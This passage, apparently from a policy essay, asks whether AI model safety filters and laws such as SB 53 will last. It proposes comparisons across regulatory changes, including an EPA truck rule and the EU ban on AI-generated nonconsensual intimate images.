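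Filters on closed models can't yet be placed on this scale. Anthropic's have lasted at least ten months, but with a company policy supporting them and a very low running cost, and nobody has observed whether they would last if either were missing. How long the three surviving laws will last is also unknown. With so few cases and such short histories, any claim about whether the filters will outlast SB 53 would be a guess.

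Better evidence will come from cases where the rule differs but the technology stays the same. If EPA ends the slowdown requirement, researchers could compare how many similar trucks run without exhaust fluid before and after the change. The EU's ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026, allows a comparison between places. If developers keep strong image safeguards in Europe and loosen them elsewhere, the law is keeping the European safeguards in place. If they keep them everywhere, there is another reason, which could be the safeguards' low cost, fear of another scandal, or the savings from maintaining one version of the product.
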